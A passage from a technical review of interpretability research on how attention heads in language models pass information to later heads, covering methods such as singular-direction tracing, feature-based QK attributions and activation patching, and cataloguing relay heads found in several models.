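Their solution is to find the few directions that account for a particular attention score. Singular value decomposition splits a head's QK matrix into at most 64 pieces in GPT-2 small, so the score, before scaling, becomes a sum of 64 terms:

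$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i^T u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^T x_j)$$

Each term is the product of three numbers: how far the vector at position $i$ points along a query direction $u_k$, the singular value $\sigma_k$, and how far the vector at position $j$ points along the matching key direction $v_k$. Franco and Crovella find the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less and treat it as noise. The remaining terms are the signal. If the terms are 5, 3, 1.5, 1, −0.5 and −2, the last four add up to zero, so the signal is the first two. In real prompts, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three.

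They then measure how much an earlier head wrote along the signal's directions. If its output at position $i$ is $o_i$ and $S$ is the set of signal terms, its contribution through the query is

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k^T o_i$$

For the key, $v_k$ replaces $u_k$ and the output comes from position $j$. Q- and K-composition therefore get separate scores. Repeating the calculation for each contributing head traces the route back through the model.

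This method selects directions again for each prompt and pair of tokens, whereas Merullo and colleagues searched for composing components in the weights. Franco and Crovella applied it to 256 indirect object prompts, limiting the trace to heads that put more than half their attention on one token other than the first. The trace generally led back to small groups of heads that included those already known to play a role in the task. It covered only attention heads, not MLPs.

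### From directions to signals

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, ACC++, which also includes the MLPs and token embeddings and replaces the noise rule with a test on the attention weight. Every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction is a candidate signal. The method uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then subtracts them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals form the links of the circuit.

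This procedure can find heads that matter only together. In the earlier example, where two senders each add 3 to the score for "Mary", subtracting one sender's contribution leaves the weight at 0.87. With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure then subtracts the other's, so both heads enter the circuit. But it still misses a backup head that writes nothing along these directions in the intact run.

ACC++ also works with rotary position embeddings. The distance between two tokens is known on a given prompt, so the method can apply the rotation to the token vectors and keep a single QK matrix for each head.

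The circuits are much smaller than those from an intermediate version of the method, ACC. For indirect object identification, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Smaller circuits are easier to read, but they show only that fewer signals are enough to push the attention weight below the threshold. Franco and colleagues also checked the effect on the task and found that removing selected signals often changed performance while barely altering the residual stream.

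They then asked a language model to describe each signal from the contexts where it was strongest, and tested whether the description fitted those contexts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description can meet this standard without being complete, because it only has to do better than chance.

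The method finds a separate circuit for each prompt, so it can reveal differences that averaging across prompts would hide. In GPT-2 small, the indirect object circuit depended strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it depended more on details of wording. Across four languages, models reused many of the same components but often sent language-specific signals between them, which a map of only which heads communicate would miss.

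The trace has two limitations for studying relay heads. First, it explains where heads attend, so it follows queries and keys but not values. In the indirect object circuit, head 3.0 affects head 8.6 mainly through 8.6's values, so the trace could miss this link while recovering 3.0's weaker influence on 8.6's keys. Second, singular directions are perpendicular by construction, but the directions a model uses to represent information need not be. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second limitation by using contrasts between inputs to find low-dimensional, interpretable parts of the query and key space.

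### Attention scores as products of features

Kamath and colleagues took their directions from the residual stream instead of from each head's weights. They started from the attribution graph, which maps one run of a model. Its points are features, and its lines show how strongly one feature affects another. To make these effects linear, the earlier graphs froze all attention patterns and added up every path through the heads. They could show that information moved from one token to another, but not which heads moved it or why those heads attended to the first token.

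To explain where a head attends, Kamath and colleagues first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few active features. The residual vector at position $i$ becomes

$$x_i = \sum_f a_f v_f + b + e_i$$

Each feature has a direction $v_f$ and an activation $a_f$. The bias $b$ is constant, and the error $e_i$ is whatever the features fail to capture. Substituting this for the query and key positions splits the attention score, before scaling, into products of pairs:

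$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, a_g\; v_f^T W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $f$ runs over the features at the query position and $g$ over those at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and sort them by size. For example, if a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and $v_f^T W_{QK} v_g$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

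### Head loadings

The other half of the method identifies which heads carry a given connection between features. The number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. GPT-2 small has 13 options per layer, so there are 2,197 chains across three layers and about 4.8 million across six. Calculating every chain's share of a connection soon becomes impractical.

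Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing features at every layer and drawing connections only between adjacent layers. Each connection then crosses one attention layer, so it can involve several heads in parallel but not a chain of heads. A longer route appears as a series of connections, with readable features at every step.

For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, each head's contribution, or head loading, is

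$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^T\, W^h_{OV}\, v_s\right) A^h_{ij}$$

A head's loading is the product of the two features' activations, an OV term that measures how well the head's OV circuit converts one feature into the other, and the head's attention from $i$ to $j$. If the activations are 4 and 2, a head with an OV term of 0.5 and attention of 0.9 has a loading of 3.6. A second head with an OV term of 1.5 and attention of 0.2 has a loading of 2.4, which is 40% of their total despite its low attention. The rest of the connection comes from the MLP and, if the two features are at the same position, from what the residual stream carries forward.

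To trace a relay, one starts with a receiver with a high loading and looks up the query and key features behind its attention score. The loadings on the connections into those features then show which earlier heads supplied them.

### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues applied this to the "Aunt Sally" prompt from their steering experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The older graph showed a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model had attended to "Sally".

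A small set of heads carried that connection. Their QK attributions suggested that they combined two rules: attend to any name, and attend especially to names of aunts or uncles. The second rule requires information about "Aunt" to have already reached the position of "Sally". Another small set of heads, earlier in the model, moved it there by converting "Aunt" features into "last token was Aunt" features. These heads attended from "Sally" to "Aunt" because a query-side feature for first names matched a key-side feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

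K-composition links the two sets of heads, as in an ordinary induction pair, but they match on a category as well as on a token. The steering experiment, which suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the later heads' keys, supports the second step. Only attributions support the account of the first step, and it leaves out token distance, which probably matters when a text contains several titles and names.

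Several matches can also operate independently. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", which the model completed with "Sue", one match paired "Mary" with the token after "Mary", and another paired two aunt-or-uncle features. The cross terms were weak, so a single direction could not have described the interaction.

### Correct and incorrect answers

Another prompt asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and the model answered "B". The heads that carried "B" to the output attended to option B because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. Part of this attention came from the query's constant bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. Features for a multiple-choice context strengthened this tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B, sometimes while also adding it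 to option A or C, and report that the experiments validated it. They couldn't fully explain where the "correct answer" features came from, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

In the clearest case, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this. Broadly similar features on "banana" contributed to both answers, but different heads carried them. "Concordance heads" attended from "yellow" to "banana", and "discordance heads" from "red" to "banana". A graph that adds up all heads would hide this difference.

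On the prompt with "yellow", Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature in these heads' queries and added a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer, but that doesn't show how much the head normally contributes.

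### What the feature method leaves out

QK attributions explain an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. Suppose head 9.9 gives "Mary" and "John" a score of 5 each, and every other position is negligible, so "Mary" gets half the attention. If the S-Inhibition Heads lower the score for "John" to 2, the share for "Mary" rises to 0.95, yet the attributions for "Mary" don't change. The cause is in the negative terms for "John". Kamath and colleagues' method calculates these terms, but a person still has to find the important ones.

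Placing autoencoder features on the residual stream at every layer leaves the steps through MLPs nonlinear, so an attribution may hold only for the exact prompt and may be hard to interpret. The older graphs avoided this nonlinearity by using transcoders, which replace each MLP with features that interact linearly. Kamath and colleagues accepted the nonlinear steps because the alternatives accumulated more error across layers. The autoencoder features also miss the distance information that rotary position embeddings add.

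The attributions are still useful for finding relays that are not apparent from the tokens alone. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in the same model that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The key at "a" contained a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had written there after attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This supports their view that the later head responds to a mismatch between places, although removing the earlier head's output would have tested the relay more directly.

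Researchers outside Anthropic can now make similar maps. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a version from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that adds attention to attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Whether heads are the right unit

All these maps assign work to individual heads, but an attention layer may divide one computation among several. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this by training features to reproduce an attention layer's output. Each feature could move between tokens using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. Some loss was inevitable, because a mixture is more flexible than a single head. The researchers called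 the result a moderate update towards the idea that features are spread across heads.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, provide more direct evidence from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one. Training favours a decomposition in which only a few pieces matter for any token. The rest must be removable in any combination, including those chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. The query and key pieces can span all the heads in a layer, and none of those pieces in layer 1 was confined to a single head.

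Head 1.1 in this model looks like an ordinary previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. Calling 1.1 "the previous-token head" would therefore identify only part of a mechanism that several heads share.

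This outcome is partly due to the method, which favors a description that uses one piece for several heads doing the same thing. The heads also aren't duplicates, since their OV circuits seem to read largely different parts of the preceding token's vector, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention features are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. The previous-token result doesn't contradict them, because head 1.1 is quite readable by itself, and they are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head and emerges only from the group.

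A head can also be too large a unit of analysis. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the parts of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. A trace on one prompt would probably reveal only one of them.

Causal results about heads are still valid. Each head calculates its own softmax, and an experimenter can replace its output or its contribution to another head even if heads turn out not to be the best unit of analysis. If patching the link from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, the model depends on that link for those prompts. A head-level map can support that claim, but it can't establish that 8.6 does only this job, that no other head shares the job, or that everything 8.6 writes belongs to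 the same signal.

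## Testing what information the route carries

Even if patching shows that the link from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 matters, 8.6 might be sending the name "John", the position of its earlier mention, or something else. A full account of the route makes three separate claims:

- The route matters, so changing what passes along it changes the answer.
- The information is present, so the vectors on the route differ according to it.
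- The receiver uses the information, so changing only that information changes the receiver's behaviour as predicted.

Researchers often support the second claim with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can predict from head 8.6's output whether the repeated name came first or second, the output contains that information, but head 9.9 may not use it, because it may read different directions in the vector than the probe does. Suppose a relay writes two numbers, the first for position and the second for the name, and the receiver's query weights multiply the first by 0 and the second by 3. A probe on the first number would always predict position correctly, yet changing that number would not affect the query. Ma and Rui found a real example in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, where rhyme information at the newline is readable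 but hardly used.

### Separating a name from its position

Contrast prompts can test the third claim if they change one kind of information at a time. Wang and colleagues proposed that the S-Inhibition Heads send two signals. The token signal is the repeated name itself, and the position signal is where that name first occurred. Prompts like these separate them:

| Prompt | Repeated name | Its earlier mention |
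|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…" (original) | John | Second name |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…" | John | First name |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave…" | Mary | Second name |

Suppose we insert a sender's output from the second prompt into the original run. If the sender conveys only position, the Name Mover Heads should now avoid the first name, "Mary". If it conveys only the name, nothing should change. Using the third prompt reverses these predictions.

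Wang and colleagues found that both signals mattered for the S-Inhibition Heads, but position mattered more than the name. Together, the two signals accounted for the whole average difference in the Name Mover Heads' attention to the two names. They then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads together. Altering the position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did, while changing the name but keeping it at the same position lowered it less than 8% as much.

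The early heads therefore mainly pass on a pointer. The token signal probably comes from the second "John", since the S-Inhibition Heads attend to that position and the residual stream there already contains the name. The result covers the early heads as a group, so it doesn't show how much head 3.0 contributes.

"Position" is also ambiguous here. Swapping the first two names changes both the token number of the earlier mention and its order among the names. Adding words before the first name would change only the token number.

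### Steering a channel

Merullo and colleagues tested the content more directly, using the components they had found by decomposing the heads' weights. Each component writes in only one direction, so a single number, α, determines what it sends. They took 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first, and replaced the output of S-Inhibition Head 8.10 with α times the direction of component 8.10.1.

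Lowering α made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and raising it made the head attend less to the second, whichever name was correct. The inserted vector came from the weights and was the same for every prompt, so it couldn't have contained "John" or "Mary". Random heads and other components did not have this effect. This suggests that the signal carries the order of the names.

Merullo and colleagues could also use the two-dimensional channel of Duplicate Token Head 3.0 to control which name head 9.9 avoided. They added vectors from this channel at one of the first two names, just before the S-Inhibition Heads. But in the claimed route, head 3.0 writes at the second "John", so the experiment is better evidence about what the channel can convey than about the route itself.

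A shift in attention need not change the answer, so they also exchanged the contents of the inhibition channels between closely matched prompts. They measured the fractional drop in the logit difference:

$$1 - \frac{Y_{\text{patched}}}{Y_{\text{original}}}$$

A 100% drop in the logit difference leaves no average preference between the names, and a 200% drop fully reverses the original preference. The exchange caused a 97.5% drop, which would reduce a logit difference of 3.5 to about 0.09. The model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. The channels therefore carry much of the signal that selects the name, but not enough to reverse most answers.

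### Recalling an item from a list

In ordinary web text, the S-Inhibition Heads are most active in lists and in places where repetition would be wrong. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested whether the same channels help GPT-2 small find a missing item. Their "laundry list" prompts name several objects, then repeat all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

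Changing one component could direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues then varied three components together, each from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, for a total of 9,261 combinations. Combinations in different regions of this three-dimensional space directed the head to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

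Setting the components to the region for the correct position raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. This shows that the mover head can follow a better pointer than the model normally supplies, but it isn't a practical way to improve recall, because the experimenters had to know the answer's position to choose the region. The evidence that crowding in this space causes the failures on long lists is weaker, because it rests mainly on the two appearing together.

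### A different answer for each kind of information

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses prompts that distinguish several kinds of information at once. It tests Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The text is a question about which letter is in one of the shapes, followed by "Answer:", so the model has to give the letter straight after the colon.

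The original and contrast runs use different images and ask about different shapes. Here is an invented pair that follows the study's rules:

| Run | Shape in question | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Star | Star, B | Heart, F | Circle, H | Square, N |
| Contrast | Heart | Circle, S | Square, U | Heart, W | Star, Y |

The answer after a patch reveals what the patch moved into the original run:

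| Information moved | Answer |
|---|---|
| None that affects the answer | B |
| The contrast run's finished answer | W |
| A pointer to panel 3 | H |
| The request for a heart | F |
| The contrast image's layout, with the star in panel 4 | N |

A fall in the score for B would be compatible with any of the last four rows, so a single logit difference couldn't distinguish them.

The researchers first replaced the whole residual vector at the colon. Up to layer 20, this left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. In layers 23 to 29, the patch moved the pointer, most often at layer 24 (78.6% of cases). From layer 30 on, it copied the contrast letter in at least 95% of cases.

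They traced the pointer back to the word that names the shape. At that word, 16 "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 match the request against the image. The researchers changed different inputs and outputs there:

| Taken from the contrast run | Expected answer in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | F (request) | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | N (layout) | 83.1% |
| Both queries and image keys | H (pointer) | 95.0% |
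| Outputs of the 16 binding heads | H (pointer) | 85.9% |
| Image values read by the 16 binding heads | B (no change) | 95.4% |

The binding heads therefore write which panel to use, without the letter in it. Other heads must bring this pointer to the colon.

### Testing the relay heads

To find those heads, the researchers patched the values that each of the model's 1,152 heads read at the colon. They ranked the heads on 200 prompt pairs, chose a group of 16 using another 100, and tested it on 500 new pairs. Four experiments support calling them relay heads:

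| Experiment at the colon | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The relay heads read values from the contrast run | Pointer moves in 87.5% of cases | The heads carry mainly the letter, the request or the layout |
| The relay heads can't attend to the text | Original answer survives in 7.8%, or 99.8% when random heads are blocked | The model can do without these heads, or blocking any 16 heads in these layers is as harmful |
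| The relay heads read values from an original run in which only the binding heads' outputs were changed | Pointer moves in 89.0% | The pointer comes from some other difference between the two prompts or images |
| The binding heads' outputs stay changed, but the relay heads read the original values | Original answer returns in 99.8% | Another route can deliver the changed pointer strongly enough to override the relay heads |

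The first experiment kept the relay heads' attention weights fixed. Replacing only their queries left the answer unchanged in 86.9% of cases, and replacing only their text keys left it unchanged in 99.2%, so the values carry most of the pointer.

The blocking experiment is less specific, because it prevents the relay heads from reading anything in the text, but another measurement supports the pointer account. The researchers checked 100 heads known from earlier work to attend to relevant parts of an image. With the relay heads blocked, these 100 heads attended most to the correct panel in only 19.1% of cases, compared with 97.9% when random heads were blocked and about 25% expected by chance.

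In the third experiment, the rest of the model receives information from the changed run only through the relay heads. The paper's main text describes these heads as reading only the shape word, but its appendix suggests that they also read later words. When they read the contrast run's values from the shape word alone, the pointer moved in only 47.3% of cases, probably because some of the information had already reached intermediate positions. This would also explain why the model usually kept its answer when either the direct or the indirect path was blocked. With both blocked, it kept its answer in only 25.3% of cases.

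The 99.8% result in the fourth experiment doesn't rule out another route. Restoring the relay heads' values also restores the original pointer, which could outweigh a weaker copy of the changed pointer arriving by that route. The label "relay head" fits some of the 16 heads less well than others. Four also belong to the group that reads the image, and head 35.25 is in the last layer, so no later attention head can use its output.

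The receivers are 32 "gaze heads", which use the pointer to find the right panel. Patching their queries from the contrast run moved the pointer in 74.0% of cases. In another test, the researchers changed the binding heads' outputs but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values. The model returned to its original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held random heads' queries instead, the answer still followed the changed pointer in 86.5% of cases. This is direct evidence that the gaze heads use the pointer through their queries.

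### Narrower contents and the limits of probes

The same study also included an experiment to distinguish three ways the model could keep track of its progress through a list. In the contrast run, the model had already written the letters from panels 2 and 4. In the original run, it had written nothing, and the shape in question was in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The researchers copied the vector at the last comma in the contrast run to the colon in the original run.

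The model should skip two matches and choose panel 3 if the vector carried a count of two answers, panel 1 if it carried the set of finished panels, and panel 6 if it carried "finished up to panel 4". Patches at layers 13 to 18 mostly gave the result expected from a count (77.8–90.8%), but at layer 20 the model chose panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, so a claim about what a position carries has to specify the layer.

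Probes gave less reliable evidence. At the shape word, a probe identified the first matching panel every time, although the binding heads marked all matching panels almost equally. A second probe, given only the scores for whether each panel matched, was right in 92.8% of cases. So a probe can compute an answer from other information, even if the model has no separate signal for it.

A probe at the comma identified the next panel with 100% accuracy at layer 20. But when the researchers hid that panel from the text tokens from layer 20 onward, the model skipped to the following match in 72.2% of lists, so its choice could still change after the probe could read the next panel.

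### When a patch opens a new path

Changing only one direction of a vector seems a more precise test than replacing the whole vector, but it can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how. If $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors from the original and contrast prompts, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

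$$z_{\text{patched}} = z + (v^Tz' - v^Tz)\,v$$

The problem occurs when $v$ combines two unrelated directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The activation along the dormant direction is the same on both prompts, but changing it would affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second number plus the third. Its output always equals $x$. With an original input of 1 and a contrast input of 5, the results are:

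| What the patch changes | Internal vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first two numbers, separately or both in full | (5, 0, 1) or unchanged | 1 |
| One direction that combines the first two equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch spreads the difference in the first number across the first two. This changes the second number, which is always zero without patching, and the output becomes 5. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the first two numbers carry the input to the output, though normally only the third does.

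Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP, at the last token, so that patching it would make the model respond as if the first two names had changed places. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after layer 8:

| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole vector |
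|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The numbers are fractional drops in the logit difference. The MLP direction had a substantial effect, but exchanging the whole MLP vector slightly strengthened the original answer. This MLP has 3,072 hidden activations and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

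The residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers write at a position passes through it, so there is no separate path around the vector that a patch could imitate.

### The dispute and the checks

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations often vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction isn't false just because part of it is disconnected. In the small network, the true direction is the third number. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, only 20% of its effect remained.

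This calculation uses the shortened direction without rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network it restores the full effect, giving an output of 5. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether removing the disconnected part is a good test.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about how to measure success. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. A large fractional drop in the logit difference can also be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter if patching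 it halves the logit difference, even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

Despite their dispute, both groups locate GPT-2's position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and conclude that the MLPs carry hardly any of it. Wu and colleagues add that directions trained on single heads in layer 8 never produced the expected change of answer, and even heads 8.6 and 8.10 together did so in less than 20% of cases. A single relay head may therefore carry part of a signal without being able to reverse the answer.

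Several checks follow from this work:

- Patch the whole component as well. If it has no effect but one of its directions does, the patch may have opened a new path.
- Remove the part that later weights can't read, rescale the rest and repeat the patch.
- Find out which earlier heads write along the direction and whether the receiver reads it. The residual direction passed this check. The S-Inhibition Heads write along it, and its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the Name Mover Heads' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.
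- Train the direction on many examples and test it on new ones. Wu and colleagues criticize Makelov and colleagues' experiments on factual recall for training each direction on a single pair of facts. The name experiments did use separate test prompts.
- Report how often the answer changes as well as the logit difference.

The Qwen3-VL experiments largely avoid this problem because they replace whole value vectors instead of searching for a direction that changes the answer. Merullo and colleagues also took their directions from the weights, without training them to produce an effect, but their steering experiments may have used larger values than the heads normally produce. The 97.5% drop after exchanging values between real prompts is therefore better evidence of what the channels normally carry.

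## Relay heads found so far

A researcher who finds a likely relay head can compare it with relays in other models. In the table, an arrow means that the heads or positions on its left supply information to those on its right.

| Model and task | Sender → relay → receiver | Input used | Content carried | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model, repeated text | 0.0 → 1.5 and 1.6, with no separate relay | Key | The preceding token | Good for the link; the simplest account explains only 28% |
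| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 → 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 → 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Value, then query | Where the repeated name first occurred, and the name | Strong: patching, narrow contrasts and weights agree |
| GPT-2 Medium, colour of an object | 6.4, 9.3 → 11.6, 11.7, 12.15 → 15.14, 16.15 and others | Value, then query | Which object the question is about | Good: patching and blocking |
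| Gemma2-9B, objects that swap boxes | Group D → C → B → A | Query, value, query | Which box–object pair to look up | Good for groups of heads, untested for single routes |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, letters in an image | Layers 15–21 → 16 relay heads → 32 gaze heads | Value, then query | Which panel to read | Strong: new prompts, random heads and restoration |
| Gemma-3-27B, rhyming | Rhyme word → five heads in layers 28 and 30 → unknown | Not separated | The rhyme | Moderate: five prompt pairs |
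| Gemma2 9B, rhyming | End of first line → 30.3, 31.15 → MLPs 30–39 | Not separated | The rhyme | Moderate: patching two heads |
| Gemma-2 2B, learning from examples | Earlier examples → later examples → last separator | Key and value together | The task, and the type of its inputs and outputs | Strong for positions, weak for single heads |
| Six-layer model, paths in a tree | 0.0 → 1.0 → … → 5.0 | Value from 0.0, query between later heads | The next node up the tree | Strong for paths of up to five steps |
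| Four-layer model, Python docstrings | 1.4 → 2.0 → 3.0, 3.6 and 0.2 → 1.4 → 3.0, 3.6 | Value, then key; key, then query | The name of the preceding argument | Moderate: patching and attention patterns |
| Qwen3-4B, reporting an altered token | Unknown → 24.29, 24.31 → output | Attention pattern | Which token to report | Good, but weaker in Gemma-3-12B |

In four rows (indirect objects, coloured objects, swapped boxes and image panels), a relay head receives information through its values and then changes a later head's query. It passes on something closer to information about where to attend than to the answer itself. A middle-layer head would fit this pattern if it had little direct effect on the logits but changed where a later head attends. The pattern may partly reflect the search method, because three of the four circuits come from the same backward search, which starts from heads that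 copy the answer.

### Gathering information at an intermediate token

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. After "France – Paris, Canada – Ottawa, Japan –", a model should continue with "Tokyo". *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B does this on five tasks. Each example has an input, a separator and an output, and the model answers at the last separator.

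They looked for links between positions before looking for heads. To cut the link from one position to another, they replaced the first position's keys and values with those from a prompt of random words, but only when the second position attended to it. They did this in every layer and head at once, so the test can't distinguish K-composition from V-composition.

In the simplest account, each output gathers information from its own input, and the last separator then collects information from all the outputs and the new input. When every other link was cut, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalizing words and naming capitals. Adding links between the examples, such as from "Paris" to "Ottawa", brought all five tasks to at least 90% with ten examples. "Ottawa" is then an intermediate position that holds information from the earlier example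 before the last separator reads it.

The 90% figure partly reflects selection, because Bakalova and colleagues chose the links by their accuracy in this model. The same links also explained at least 90% of performance in Gemma-2 9B and 27B, which is stronger evidence because those models were not used to choose the links.

Bakalova and colleagues then changed the information the links carried. Performance held up when the outputs sent the last separator information from other correct country–capital pairs, but collapsed when the pairs were mismatched, as in "France – London". The links from the outputs to the last separator therefore carry the relationship between input and output but not the particular words. The exception was a task that matches athletes to sports, where mismatched pairs preserved over 90% of the accuracy. For that task, the model apparently needs only the information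 that the inputs are people and the outputs are sports. The links between outputs mainly carry the type of output, such as capital cities.

The intermediate step matters more when examples conflict. In a past-tense task, verbs like "put" are ambiguous because copying them also gives the right answer. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model still scored 95%, but the two-step circuit scored only 56%, down from 93% on ordinary verbs. A larger set of links between positions restored 89.9%. Replacing the information from the unambiguous examples with information from a prompt that had no ambiguous examples sharply reduced accuracy. The information from the unambiguous examples therefore seems to change in response to the ambiguous ones, letting it override the misleading evidence.

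Gradient estimates placed most links between examples in the lower half of the model and most of the final collection in the middle and upper layers. But Bakalova and colleagues didn't interpret individual heads, so their evidence is stronger for relay positions than for relay heads.

### One step per layer

A chain of heads can also carry out a search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with one head per layer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges as pairs of nodes, followed by a goal and the root. The model then writes the path from root to goal, which it did correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

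Suppose the edges include 1→2, 2→5 and 5→9, the root is 1 and the goal is 9. The model has to write "2" next, but only the goal tells it which branch to take, so it works backwards:

1. At each edge's second node, head 0.0 adds the identity of the first node. At the final position, it copies the goal, 9.
2. Head 1.0 looks for the edge that ends in 9 and copies its first node, 5, to the final position.
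3. Head 2.0 looks for the edge that ends in 5 and copies 2. Since 2 comes directly after the root, it is the next step.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the later heads deduction heads. Like an induction head, a deduction head finds an earlier copy of the current token, but it copies what came before it rather than what came after. Head 0.0 therefore acts through a deduction head's values, and each deduction head sets the query for the next.

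They tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input where the hypothesis predicts it carries the same information. For head 2.0, they used another tree with the same node two edges above the goal. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges, the longest that the five deduction heads can trace. This is strong evidence about what head 2.0's output contains, because the two trees could otherwise differ.

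For longer paths, the model also searches from other nodes at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and merges the results at the final position. Replacing the vectors at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges and a large effect on paths longer than five. The last two heads also behaved differently on the longer paths, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own. The name "deduction head" therefore doesn't describe them on every input.

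The task is artificial, and the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards. More than one head can contribute to a single step. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a model that follows chains of variable assignments back to a number, and found that the first step depended mainly on head 6.5 but also on head 7.7.

### Selecting which position to report

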